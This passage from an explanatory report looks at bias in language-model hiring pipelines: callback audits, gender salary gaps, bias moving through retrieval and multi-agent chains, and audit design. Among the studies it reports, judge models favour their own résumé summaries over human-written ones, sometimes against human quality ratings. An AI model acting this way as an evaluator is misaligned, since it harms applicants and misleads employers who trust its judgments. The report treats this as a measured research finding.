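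Only GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023, favoured White names. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names. The table gives six of the models, with the last column calculated from the published counts:

| Model | Applicants called | White rate minus Black rate | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% |
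| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% |

GPT-oss-120b has almost no average gap, yet it gave different answers in nearly 12% of pairs. Because it called so few applicants, roughly 45% of those it called were paired with an otherwise identical applicant it rejected. This looks like symmetric instability, but the study includes neither reruns nor same-group name swaps. The researchers treat the outputs as deterministic because they turned off random word choice. However, identical requests can still sometimes return different answers, so some of these differences may be noise.

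Gao and colleagues interpret the results as showing that bias reversed between generations of models. The evidence that models favoured White applicants before 2024 comes only from GPT-3.5, so the later results are more informative than the trend.

Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, and the other two showed no significant gender gap. The largest gap was 5.8 percentage points, in Claude 3 Haiku. Because that model selected only a quarter of applicants, this gap put men's impact ratio (their selection rate divided by women's) at about 0.79, just below the usual warning threshold of 0.8.

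A model can favour women on one question and men on another. In the callback test, GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked the same model to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and its estimates averaged $899 higher for men. All five models in their study gave men higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8%.

The salary study changed the applicant's description as well as the name, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of the four models still gave men higher estimates when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior HR expert.

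### When a model has to choose

Asking a model to choose between two candidates can produce much larger gaps. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) used 332,044 job advertisements from India and asked several open models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman. Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time and Gemma 87.3%. These lopsided choices needn't reflect a strong preference, as in the tests Rozado describes.

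Castleman and colleagues gave nine models pairs of résumés that listed the same qualifications in different words but carried different demographic signals, such as names or awards. The models could answer that neither candidate was better. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 identified 98% of ties and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. When the models had to choose, they picked White men least often overall, though GPT-5's choices were nearly even.

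A model that recognises ties can still miss real differences. When one candidate had a single extra qualification, GPT-5 chose that person in 83% to 90% of pairs. With three extra qualifications, it did so in at least 98%. A model is therefore most likely to overlook a real advantage when candidates are close, which is also when an irrelevant detail can most easily change the result.

Wording can change a ranking even when no demographic detail changes. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote résumés for 102 invented candidates, then made versions with the same facts but different wording or layout. Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared candidates' scores in pairs to see who was ahead.

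The new presentation changed the result in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons relative to the original résumés, depending on the model. The paper calls these changes reversals, but they also include ties that became leads and leads that became ties. The most accurate model gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs, yet its results changed in nearly 30% of comparisons. This matters for pipelines because even an accurate summary presents the candidate's record in a new way.

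### Identical CVs in commercial tools

Commercial tools can also be unstable. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, through their free trials in January and February 2026. According to its report *Humanless Resources?* (2026), staff submitted the same CV to ten identical job listings. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for a legal job and from 1.9 to 3.3 for a technology job. Manatal was steadier, giving eight of the ten technology applications the same score. Both platforms also wrote different summaries for identical candidates.

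When the group set Talenteria to reject legal applicants who scored below 6, two applications fell below the cut-off while other identical ones passed. The filter also had a separate fault, because the software left those two unsorted instead of rejecting them, along with one that had scored 7.

These tests give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance in a commercial product, but they can't show demographic bias because they involved no name swaps. With a range of 1.73 points, Keisha could move from 6 to 7 just by applying again. Talenteria (2026) replied that it had since moved from GPT-4-generation models to the GPT-5 family and changed its scoring, so the figures may not describe its current product. Manatal did not respond.

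Both platforms also gave higher scores to CVs written by ChatGPT, even though these had unfilled placeholders for a degree or research topic. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that staff had given ChatGPT the entire job listing, and Talenteria suggested that the CVs scored well because they repeated the listing's terms. The test can't separate this effect from a preference for AI-written text.

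### When a related model wrote the text

A controlled study did find such a preference. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common, and had language models write a new opening summary for each from the rest of the résumé. A model then saw only two summaries of the same candidate, one written by a person and one it had written itself, and chose the stronger.

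The larger models showed a *self-preference bias* of 67% to 82% after adjustment for measurable features such as length, vocabulary and tone. This is the gap between how often a model chooses its own text and how often it chooses the alternative. GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The models also chose their own summaries in cases where human raters judged the human-written one better.

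To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers had models choose four finalists from pools of ten summaries, with one human-written and one AI-written summary for each of five candidates. Across 24 occupations, the AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted.

However, comparing a model's text with a person's can't show whether the model prefers its own writing or AI writing in general. The evidence that models prefer their own writing is weaker. When the alternative came from another model, DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own summaries by 12 to 15.5 percentage points after adjustment, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of these preferences between models was statistically significant when the researchers used human ratings to control for quality.

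Models may favour their own text because they recognise its style. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that were better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. Predictability could also explain the preference. A language model writes by choosing words it rates as likely, so its own text is unusually predictable to it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to this predictability. A related model may have learned from similar data, making the same phrases predictable to it too.

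The evidence on related models is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found no preference among Llama and Mistral models for their own family. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied an indirect form of this preference, in which a judge grades a model that learned from another model's text. The judge's bias averaged 23.6% when the judge itself had written that text, 8.9% when another model in the same series had written it, and 2.8% when the writer was from a different series in the same family.

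If one model summarises every application and a related model scores them, all the candidates benefit from the scoring model's preference for a familiar style, so their scores may rise without changing the ranking. The preference could change the ranking if only some candidates have summaries, or if two different models write them. It could also do so if the summariser copies phrases from résumés that applicants wrote with AI. Xu and colleagues warn that unequal access to AI writing tools could then turn a preference for a writing style into a disadvantage for particular social groups.

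Summarising might instead reduce that disadvantage, because it rewrites human and AI résumés in the same style. Xu and colleagues' design could test this by adding a step in which a single model summarises both versions of each résumé. A related and an unrelated model would then score the summaries.

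## Does bias grow as text passes from model to model?

Bias sometimes grows as text passes from model to model, but less consistently than the papers' abstracts suggest. When a model is given another model's output, it usually picks up some of the bias in that output, though the amount varies by model. In chains of models that pass on their reasoning, later models tend to become more confident in a choice that an earlier one made. It is much less clear whether this puts any demographic group at a greater disadvantage.

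These experiments used general-knowledge questions, invented dilemmas, school results and financial records. None tested a hiring process from résumé to shortlist, so they are better evidence of how bias can pass between models than of how much bias passes between them in hiring.

### A straight line from retrieval to answer

*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest numerical account. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an embedding model finds a relevant document and a language model reads it before answering a question. The researchers asked questions with many correct answers, such as the name of a famous athlete, and checked whether the system named a man or a woman. In a second task, the system chose between a liberal and a conservative statement.

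They scored documents and answers on the same scale. Gender bias is the share about women minus the share about men, so it runs from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women). In the political task, −1 is all liberal and 1 is all conservative. They then described the whole system with one equation:

$$R_b = s\,E_b + L_b + \varepsilon$$

R_b is the bias of the system's answers, E_b is the bias of the retrieved documents, and L_b is the language model's bias when it answers without a document. The noise term ε covers everything else, such as irrelevant documents. The researchers call s the sensitivity, and it measures how strongly bias passes from the documents to the answers. If s is 0.8 and the retrieved documents shift by 0.1 towards women, the answers shift by 0.08 towards women. If s is 0, the documents' bias has no effect on the answers, and if s is above 1, the answers shift by more than the documents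 did.

To test the equation, Kim and colleagues made 20 embedding models with different gender biases and 20 with different political biases, then connected each one to six language models. For all six, the bias of the answers rose roughly linearly with the bias of the retrieved documents.

The paper plots these lines without listing their slopes, but two points on each line give an estimate of s. For example, with the original embedding model, the documents had a gender bias of −0.25 and Llama 8B's answers −0.62. The answers' bias reached zero when the documents' bias was 0.38, which gives an estimated slope of 0.62 / (0.38 + 0.25), or 0.98. The table gives estimates for three models, along with each model's bias when used with the original embedding model. The documents from that embedding model had a political bias of −0.43.

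| Language model | Task | Bias without documents | Bias with documents | Document bias that brings answers to zero | Estimated s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Gender | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Llama 405B | Gender | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 27B | Gender | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | Politics | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Llama 405B | Politics | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
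| Gemma 27B | Politics | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 |

When the gender bias of the retrieved documents changed, nearly all of the change carried over to the answers. For political bias, the share that carried over depended on the model, ranging from almost none in Gemma 27B to all of it in Llama 405B. The same retrieval stage could therefore do much more harm in one pipeline than in another.

### When biases add and when they offset

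The original embedding model favoured men and liberal views, as did most of the language models, but retrieval did not always make the systems more biased. It strengthened Llama 8B's gender bias from −0.52 to −0.62 and Gemma 9B's political bias from −0.14 to −0.25. However, it weakened Llama 8B's political bias from −0.85 to −0.50, even though the documents were liberal too.

The documents' bias and the model's own bias seem to combine more like an average than a sum. Across the six models and two tasks, the system's bias fell between the two in nine of the 12 cases. A model's own bias probably affects its output less when it is given a document. Llama 8B's documents were liberal, but less so than the model itself.

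The equation can accommodate this only with a large noise term. For Llama 8B on politics, the first two terms give 0.60 × (−0.43) − 0.85 = −1.11, which is outside the scale's range. The actual figure was −0.50, so ε must be 0.61, more than twice the size of the retrieval term. The equation therefore predicts well how a system will respond to a change in retrieval, but it can't predict the system's total bias from separate tests of its parts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they found the total hard to predict even when they knew both biases exactly.

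Biases offset each other when they point in opposite directions. Setting the system's bias to zero in the equation gives the best document bias:

$$E_b = -\frac{L_b + \varepsilon}{s}$$

To give neutral answers, a language model that favours men needs documents that favour women. With balanced documents, Llama 8B's answers would still have a gender bias of about −0.37. The best embedding model was therefore usually biased in the opposite direction from the language model. Gemma 27B was an exception on politics, because its answers were already so close to neutral that slightly liberal documents worked best. No embedding model could cancel Qwen 2 7B's political bias, because that bias was strong and the documents barely affected it.

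Biasing one stage to correct another has its own problems, but the result also matters for testing. A stage that looks biased on its own may keep the final output balanced, so replacing it with a neutral one could make the system worse.

### A check with stereotyped documents

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) changed the documents instead of the embedding model. They collected 64,142 sentences in pairs, one stating a stereotype and the other reversing it. They measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark whose questions often lack the information needed to answer them. For example, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the model is asked which of them was the secretary. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that go against the stereotype.

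On questions like this about gender, retrieving ten stereotyped sentences raised the score in all 16 models tested. In ten of them, the 95% confidence intervals before and after retrieval did not overlap. GPT-3.5's score rose from 5.2 to 14.5, and Qwen 72B Chat's rose from −0.5 to 12.2. Retrieving reversed stereotypes lowered the score in 13 models. (The paper reports a drop in every model, but its table shows small rises in three.) When the question included enough information to answer it, the retrieved sentences had much less effect on average.

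Like Kim and colleagues' results, these show that bias in retrieved text reaches the answer. They also show that the average bias of that text doesn't determine how biased the answer is, evidently because some sentences influence a model more than others. Zhang and colleagues compared three search methods on the full collection. GPT-3.5 had a bias score of 17.4 with the method that retrieved the smallest share of stereotyped sentences (46%), but only 9.8 with the method that retrieved the largest share (59%).

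An intermediate stage can also reduce the bias it receives. When GPT-3.5 first condensed the stereotyped sentences into a neutral summary, the bias score moved closer to zero in all four models tested. GPT-3.5's score fell from 14.5 to 6.4 and Qwen 7B's from 24.0 to 18.3. Summaries also mostly reduced group differences in the hiring experiments, although here the summariser had instructions to remove stereotypes.

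### Four agents in a chain

Longer pipelines give bias more opportunities to build up. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) tested chains of four *agents* (language models that each do one part of a larger job). They adapted 70 scenarios from Discrim-Eval, Anthropic's test for discrimination in model decisions. Each adapted scenario has three people in similar situations who differ in age, gender and race, such as three patients who need the same kidney. The first agent gives each person a probability of being the right choice and explains its reasoning. The second reads the scenario and the first agent's reasoning before giving its own answer, and so on down the chain. In the basic version, all four agents are the same model in the same role.

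The researchers measured bias with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when all three people have the same probability and rises as the probabilities become more unequal. The paper's formula first sorts the *k* probabilities from smallest to largest:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}(2l-k-1)\,p_{(l)}}{k-1}$$

By this formula, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a Gini of 0.4, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have a Gini of 0.6. The paper's worked examples give 0.267 and 0.400 for the same probabilities because they divide by *k* instead of *k* − 1. The averages in its results are also consistent with dividing by *k*. The paper's main measure, *relative Gini*, is an agent's average Gini divided by the first agent's, so the wrong divisor cancels out.

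| Model | First agent's Gini | Fourth agent's Gini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 | 0.163 | +65% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 | +52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 | +42% |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 | +41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.186 | +39% |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 | 0.194 | +29% |
| Step-1-flash | 0.070 | 0.085 | +22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.149 | 0.119 | −20% |

With three people and division by *k*, the gap between the highest and lowest probability is 1.5 times the Gini. For DeepSeek-V3, that gap grew from 20 to 28 percentage points. The Gini rose for seven models, and for five of them about half or more of the increase came at the second agent. Gemini's Gini fell, although Li and colleagues describe the amplification as consistent.

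In most models, bias still increased when the agents had different professions or tasks. In one version, an agent that evaluated the earlier answers cut DeepSeek-V3's Gini from 0.147 to 0.091, lower than at the start of the chain, but the next agent, which summarised the discussion, brought it back up to 0.148. When the researchers linked four groups of agents end to end, GPT-4o's final Gini was 2.4 times the first agent's, with most of the increase in the first group.

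### More decisive or more biased?

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly an agent distributes probability among people, regardless of who they are. It can therefore rise as a chain becomes more decisive, without any increase in demographic bias. Suppose a chain turns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% into 70%, 20% and 10% in every scenario, but favours an old man in one, a young woman in the next, and so on. The Gini coefficient rises, but no demographic group gains overall.

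Whether decisiveness does harm depends on how the system uses the probabilities. If it always picks the person with the highest probability, greater confidence in the same person doesn't change the choice. If it picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, or requires a minimum probability, the favoured person's chances improve, and any group preference behind the choices has more effect.

Li and colleagues checked which groups the system preferred, but only for DeepSeek-V3. Across the 70 scenarios, the fourth agent's top choices favoured younger people, women and Black people. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the first agent, so we can't tell whether the chain strengthened these preferences or they were just as strong at the start.

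The pattern is also hard to interpret. The agents had instructions to consider age, race and gender, which an employer would normally want a model to ignore. Some candidates were as old as 100, and preferring a 50-year-old to a 90-year-old for a kidney transplant needn't be prejudice. The candidates also weren't always equally qualified. In a hiring scenario, only one of the three had helped launch a diversity initiative, and GPT-4o's agents gave this as a reason for choosing that person. In another scenario, the decision was whether to suspend someone's account, so being chosen could be a penalty. Swapping the names, ages and pronouns between the three people in each scenario would have dealt with most of these problems.

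In a separate test, the researchers added a sentence to a visa scenario saying that young people are often behind innovative achievements. Without it, a Gemini model gave the youngest applicant, aged 40, a probability of 40%. With it, the first agent gave him 60%, and the other three gave him 70%. The paper calls the sentence neutral, but it favours the young, and the agents said they were following the prompt by taking it into account. The first agent's reading of the sentence accounted for two-thirds of the increase, and the later agents added the rest.

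### When several agents have the same bias

A clearer way to measure growth is to give agents a known bias and see how the outcomes for each group change. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with a pipeline that predicts whether students will fail an exam:

1. An explaining agent describes the patterns in the data.
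2. A predicting agent reads that description and estimates each student's risk of failing.
3. A conventional statistical model makes its own estimate. If the two predictions agree on pass or fail, the system uses the statistical model's figure.
4. If they disagree, a judge agent decides.

The researchers instructed one or more of the agents to favour male or female students. They measured the result with *Favor Bias Strength* (FBS):

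$$\text{FBS} = (b_f - r_f) + (r_o - b_o)$$

Here b is a group's predicted failure rate without the biased instruction and r is the rate with it. The subscript f marks the favoured group and o the other group. Suppose the system normally predicts that 30% of women and 30% of men will fail. If an instruction to favour women changes this to 22% of women and 35% of men, FBS is 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. Because FBS measures only how much each group's rate changes, it leaves out any gap that existed without the instruction.

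According to the paper's abstract, when all the agents have the bias, its effect on the system is greater than the sum of their separate effects. The table shows a test of this claim for the full pipeline, using data on maths students and an instruction to favour women.

| Model | Sum of the three agents' separate effects | Effect when all three have the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
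| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Only Gemini 3's results clearly support the claim. GPT-5.4's joint effect is larger than the sum, but by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. For the other three models, the joint effect is smaller than the sum. The maths test set had only about 79 students, so most of these differences could easily be noise. On a second dataset, of students taking Portuguese, Gemini 3's joint effect was 0.140 and the sum was 0.113, a much smaller difference than in the maths data.

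A simpler version with only the explaining and predicting agents gives even less support. Wu and colleagues describe the joint effect in this version as less than the sum of the separate effects. For GPT-5.4, biasing both agents had a smaller effect (0.132) than biasing the predicting agent alone (0.165).

Gemini 3's result probably comes from how the pipeline assigns cases. The judge decides only when the two predictions disagree, so biasing it alone had an effect of just 0.008. Biasing the other two agents had an effect of 0.141. Biasing all three raised the effect to 0.366, because the biased predictions caused more disagreements, which a biased judge then settled. Something similar could happen in hiring if a second model reviews only disputed or borderline applications. A test of the reviewing model alone would then find almost no effect on who gets through.

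Although Gemini 3's combined bias exceeded the sum of its parts, its pipeline was no more biased than a single biased Gemini 3 agent. When one agent made the predictions alone with the biased instruction, FBS was 0.387, slightly more than for the full pipeline with three biased agents. For Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the single agent's FBS was about two to three and a half times the pipeline's. The statistical model, which had no biased instruction, probably reduced the pipeline's bias. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with an FBS of 0.088 alone and 0.103 in the pipeline, though that difference is within the uncertainty.

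### Agents that discuss their answers

Some systems let agents exchange answers over several rounds before reaching a decision. These systems are less like a hiring pipeline, but they show how agents respond to each other's biased reasoning. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which four agents discussed questions from BBQ and two other sets, all with "unknown" as the right answer. The researchers had some agents represent a social group and told them to cooperate, debate or compete.

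The table shows the percentage of BBQ discussions that ended without a stereotyped answer from any agent, using GPT-4.1-mini.

| Setting | No assigned groups | Agents represent the groups in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| Four agents, cooperating | 93.1% | 84.3% |
| Four agents, debating | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| Four agents, competing | 86.5% | 26.7% |

Without assigned groups, cooperation and debate made almost no difference. The large drop came when agents had to compete on behalf of the groups in the question, which employers have no good reason to ask for. A four-agent discussion also fails if any one agent gives a stereotyped answer, which makes it harder for groups of agents to score well. Smaller models did worse. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.0% alone to 59.6% when four agents cooperated without assigned groups.

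Stereotypes appeared and spread most in the first round, just as most chains in the experiment by Li and colleagues changed most at the second agent. In some settings, the number of stereotyped answers more than doubled or tripled from its starting level. A small increase can produce ratios this large when few agents gave a stereotyped answer at the start.

Agents gave fewer stereotyped final answers when they saw fewer of the others' answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested groups of five cooperating agents that represented the groups in the question. With Llama 70B, 70.7% of discussions ended without a stereotyped answer when every agent could see all the others' answers, compared with 83.9% when the agents formed a chain. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 81.8% and 86.9%. The chain, which is the arrangement closest to a pipeline, was the least biased of the four tested.

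Results for financial decisions are similarly mixed. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 systems, each with three different models that discussed a case until they agreed. Twelve systems predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether a bank customer was a high credit risk. The main measure of bias was the difference in accuracy between predictions for men and predictions for women.

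In one income system, the three models had accuracy gaps of 0.108 to 0.115 on their own, but the group's gap was 0.133 or 0.136, depending on how the discussion worked. In another, the models had gaps of 0.095 to 0.109 and the group's gap was lower, at 0.092 or 0.077. The test set had 488 people, so a handful of predictions can cause changes of this size. If it had equal numbers of men and women, five more errors for either sex would shift the gap by about 0.02.

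Discussion slightly reduced bias more often than it increased it. The median change in the accuracy gap, compared with the models working alone, was -3% for income and -8% for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit. Madigan and colleagues conclude that testing the models separately can't replace testing the whole system. That seems right, though some of the largest percentage increases may reflect a tiny starting gap, and the study doesn't show how much the results would vary if the same discussions were run again.

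### What could make bias grow

One proposed cause is deference, in which a later model gives too much weight to an earlier model's answer. Li and colleagues say it caused bias to grow in their chains. The four agents were identical, so a second agent that ignored the first one's reasoning should have had about the same average Gini as the first. Something in the text it read probably made it more decisive, but the experiment doesn't show whether it deferred to the first agent's answer or was persuaded by its argument. Replacing the first agent's reasoning with an equally good case for a different person would show how readily the second agent follows whatever it reads.

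Wu and colleagues ran the closest test of whether bias passes from one agent to the next. They biased the explaining agent and left the predicting agent's instructions alone. In the two-agent version, telling the explaining agent to favour women among maths students had an effect of 0.228 for Gemini 3, about half the effect of biasing the predicting agent directly. The effect was 0.145 for Qwen. For the other three models it was between −0.031 and 0.066, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. On the Portuguese data, giving the explaining agent the same instruction had almost no effect for either Gemini 3 or Qwen. So some models pass on an earlier model's bias, but only on some tasks.

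Repetition may also make bias grow. In a DeepSeek-R1 example from the four-agent chains, the later agents reuse most of the second agent's explanation almost word for word. An agent that reads the same argument three times may treat it as three independent opinions. This differs from the anchoring in the résumé experiment, where a single evaluative sentence seemed to affect the judge's score.

Some indirect evidence suggests that repetition increases bias. Li and colleagues compared chains in which agents read all the earlier reasoning with chains in which they read only the previous agent's. The Gini coefficient rose in both, but more when agents read everything. Nguyen and colleagues found better results in less connected groups, which is also consistent with an effect of repetition. However, agents that saw more repetition also saw more text and more opinions. To isolate repetition, an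 experiment would have to compare one argument repeated three times with three different arguments of the same length.

Shared training could also contribute. Models trained on similar text may have learned the same stereotypes, so one may accept another's biased argument. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this after reading their agents' discussions, in which those representing different groups often repeated the same stereotypes and quickly agreed. They didn't test it by varying the models' training.

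Mixing models partly tests whether bias grows because the models share training. In one of the more connected arrangements, Li and colleagues found that the final Gini was 2.04 times the first agent's when every agent was GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times when every agent was DeepSeek-R1, and 1.44 times when they mixed the two. If shared training were the main cause, the mixed system should have had the smallest increase, but it fell in between. This is only one pair of models, and their training data may have overlapped a good deal. Madigan and colleagues combined different models in every system they built, but they had no same-model systems for comparison, so their results can't show whether mixing helped.

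Some of the growth may come from each agent adding its own bias rather than from one model influencing another. In the four-agent chains, every agent could see each person's age, gender and likely race. A scoring model that reads only Keisha's summary doesn't see her name, so it has less chance to add its own bias, but it also can't check the summary's wording against her résumé. Hiding the demographic details from every agent after the first would show how much of the growth comes from the text the agents pass on.

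## How can bias that builds up across stages be detected, and what does the law look at?

A tester can detect bias that builds up across stages by changing the applicant's name at one stage at a time, then at every stage at once, and comparing the results. Testing only one stage at a time can miss part of the effect. The law rarely requires such thorough testing. In the US, a rejected applicant can challenge a single stage even if the final result favours their group, but the federal agency responsible has stopped investigating such claims. The EU's main rules for hiring software don't apply until December 2027.

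### Four versions of one application

Suppose the scoring model receives Keisha's name along with her summary, perhaps because the system attaches it to every file. The name can then affect her score in two ways, by changing how the summariser words the summary and by changing how the scorer judges it. To separate them, a tester chooses the name for each model independently and averages the scores over many runs. These averages are invented:

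| Name the summariser sees | Name the scorer sees | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claire | Claire | 7.0 |
| Keisha | Claire | 6.7 |
| Claire | Keisha | 6.8 |
| Keisha | Keisha | 6.3 |

Changing the name for both models lowers the score by 0.7. Changing it only for the summariser lowers the score by 0.3, which is the effect of the summary's wording. Changing it only for the scorer lowers the score by 0.2, which is the direct effect of the name. These add up to 0.5. The remaining 0.2 is an *interaction*, an effect that appears only when both models see Keisha's name:

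$$\text{interaction} = Y_{KK} - Y_{KC} - Y_{CK} + Y_{CC} = 6.3 - 6.7 - 6.8 + 7.0 = -0.2$$

Here Y is the average score, the first letter in each subscript is the name the summariser sees (K for Keisha, C for Claire), and the second is the name the scorer sees. An interaction like this could arise if the scorer treats "supported night-shift operations" as modest phrasing when the name is Claire but as a sign of a junior role when the name is Keisha.

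Testing the two stages separately would miss the interaction. A test of the summariser would change only the summary in the scorer's input and show a drop of 0.3. A test of the scorer would probably use a standard set of summaries, written without Keisha's name, and show a drop of 0.2. Adding the two drops would predict a score of 6.5. But neither test would give the scorer Keisha's name together with a summary written under that name, which is the only combination that occurs when the pipeline scores the real Keisha.

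The difference can matter more for a shortlist than for an average score. Suppose the same shifts apply to every applicant, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the cut-off is 8. Then 25% pass when both the summariser and the scorer receive Claire-type names. This falls to 19% if only the summariser receives Keisha-type names, 21% if only the scorer does, and 13% if both do. Testing the stages separately would give impact ratios of 0.76 and 0.84, which multiply to 0.64, but the ratio for the full pipeline is 0.51.

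Large interactions occur in practice. In the exam-prediction pipeline that Wu and colleagues tested, biasing all three Gemini 3 agents had about two and a half times the effect one would predict from testing the judge separately from the other two agents. None of the hiring experiments on summaries tested all four combinations of names, so nobody knows how large the interaction is there.

How much of the gap belongs to each stage depends on the starting point. Starting from Keisha's score of 6.3, showing the summariser Claire's name raises the score by 0.5, and showing it to the scorer instead raises it by 0.4. These gains add up to more than the full gap of 0.7 because each includes the extra 0.2-point penalty that applies only when both stages see Keisha's name. A vendor starting from Claire's score of 7.0 could therefore report that its summariser lowers Keisha's score by 0.3 points, while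 a critic starting from Keisha's score reports 0.5, and both would be right. Publishing the average scores for all four combinations of names avoids this dispute.

In a mixed combination, the summary may mention Keisha by name while the scorer's file is labelled Claire. The scorer may react to the mismatch, so the tester has to replace the name and any gendered pronouns in the summary. If the scorer never receives a name, as in the original version of Keisha's pipeline, only the name given to the summariser can vary, so two combinations are enough. Each additional model that sees the name doubles the number of combinations, so three models need eight and four need sixteen.

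### How much testing is enough

The summarizer and the scorer can both vary from run to run. Scoring one summary a hundred times measures only the scorer's variation, so the tester also has to generate new summaries under the same name, as Nghiem and colleagues did. Showing the scorer each summary under both names helps too, because a lucky or unlucky phrase then affects both scores and largely cancels out when they are compared.

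An interaction between stages takes more runs to measure than the effect of one stage, because its estimate combines the noise of four averages instead of two. Suppose rescoring the same summary gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Measuring the scorer's direct effect to within 0.1 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 500 scores for each of two combinations. Measuring the interaction equally well takes about 1,000 scores for each of four combinations. The real numbers would be higher, since applicants differ in how much a name affects their scores. An audit large enough to measure each stage's effect may therefore be too small to measure the interaction.

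The audit also has to look for symmetric instability, which group averages hide. Showing that a name changes one applicant's chances takes many runs. If her chance of passing is 60% under one name and 50% under the other, a test needs nearly 400 runs under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Another method needs fewer runs per applicant. It compares, across many applicants, how often two runs disagree when the names differ with how often they disagree when the names are the same. The audit also needs to swap names within the same group, since in retrieval these swaps changed the results about as much as swaps between groups.

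A small change in score can change the outcome only for applicants near the cut-off. If 60 of 1,000 test résumés score within a point of the cut-off, hardly any decisions will change among the other 940, so the audit may look reassuring even if the borderline applicants are affected. A tester can include more borderline applications and then weight the results to match the employer's real pool. For a shortlist with a fixed number of places, the test also needs a realistic set of competing applicants.

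### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent audit of hiring software, shows that an audit's findings can depend heavily on the level at which the auditor measures. It covers 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applications went through pymetrics, a company that has applicants play short computer games to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each job, a statistical model compares an applicant's play with that of current employees and either recommends the applicant or doesn't.

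The study has data that studies of language models lack: the recommendations that real applicants received across many employers. But the systems involved were not language-model pipelines, and none of them summarised or scored a text, so the study can't show how bias passes from one stage to another.

Across all applications, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90 (52.5 / 58.3), above the warning level of 0.8.

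The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted *adverse impact*, the US legal term for a substantially lower selection rate, if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For a group with selection rate s₁ and n₁ applicants, compared with the most-selected group's s₂ and n₂, the test is

$$z = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} \ge 1.96,$$

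where p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined. By this standard, 10.62% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.32% against Asian applicants. These positions attracted a large share of applications, 25.87% of those from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the positions had recommended everyone at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

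Pooling hides such gaps when they point in different directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, imagines a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black-to-White ratio |
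|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 1.20 |
| Finance | 200 of 500 | 275 of 500 | 0.73 |
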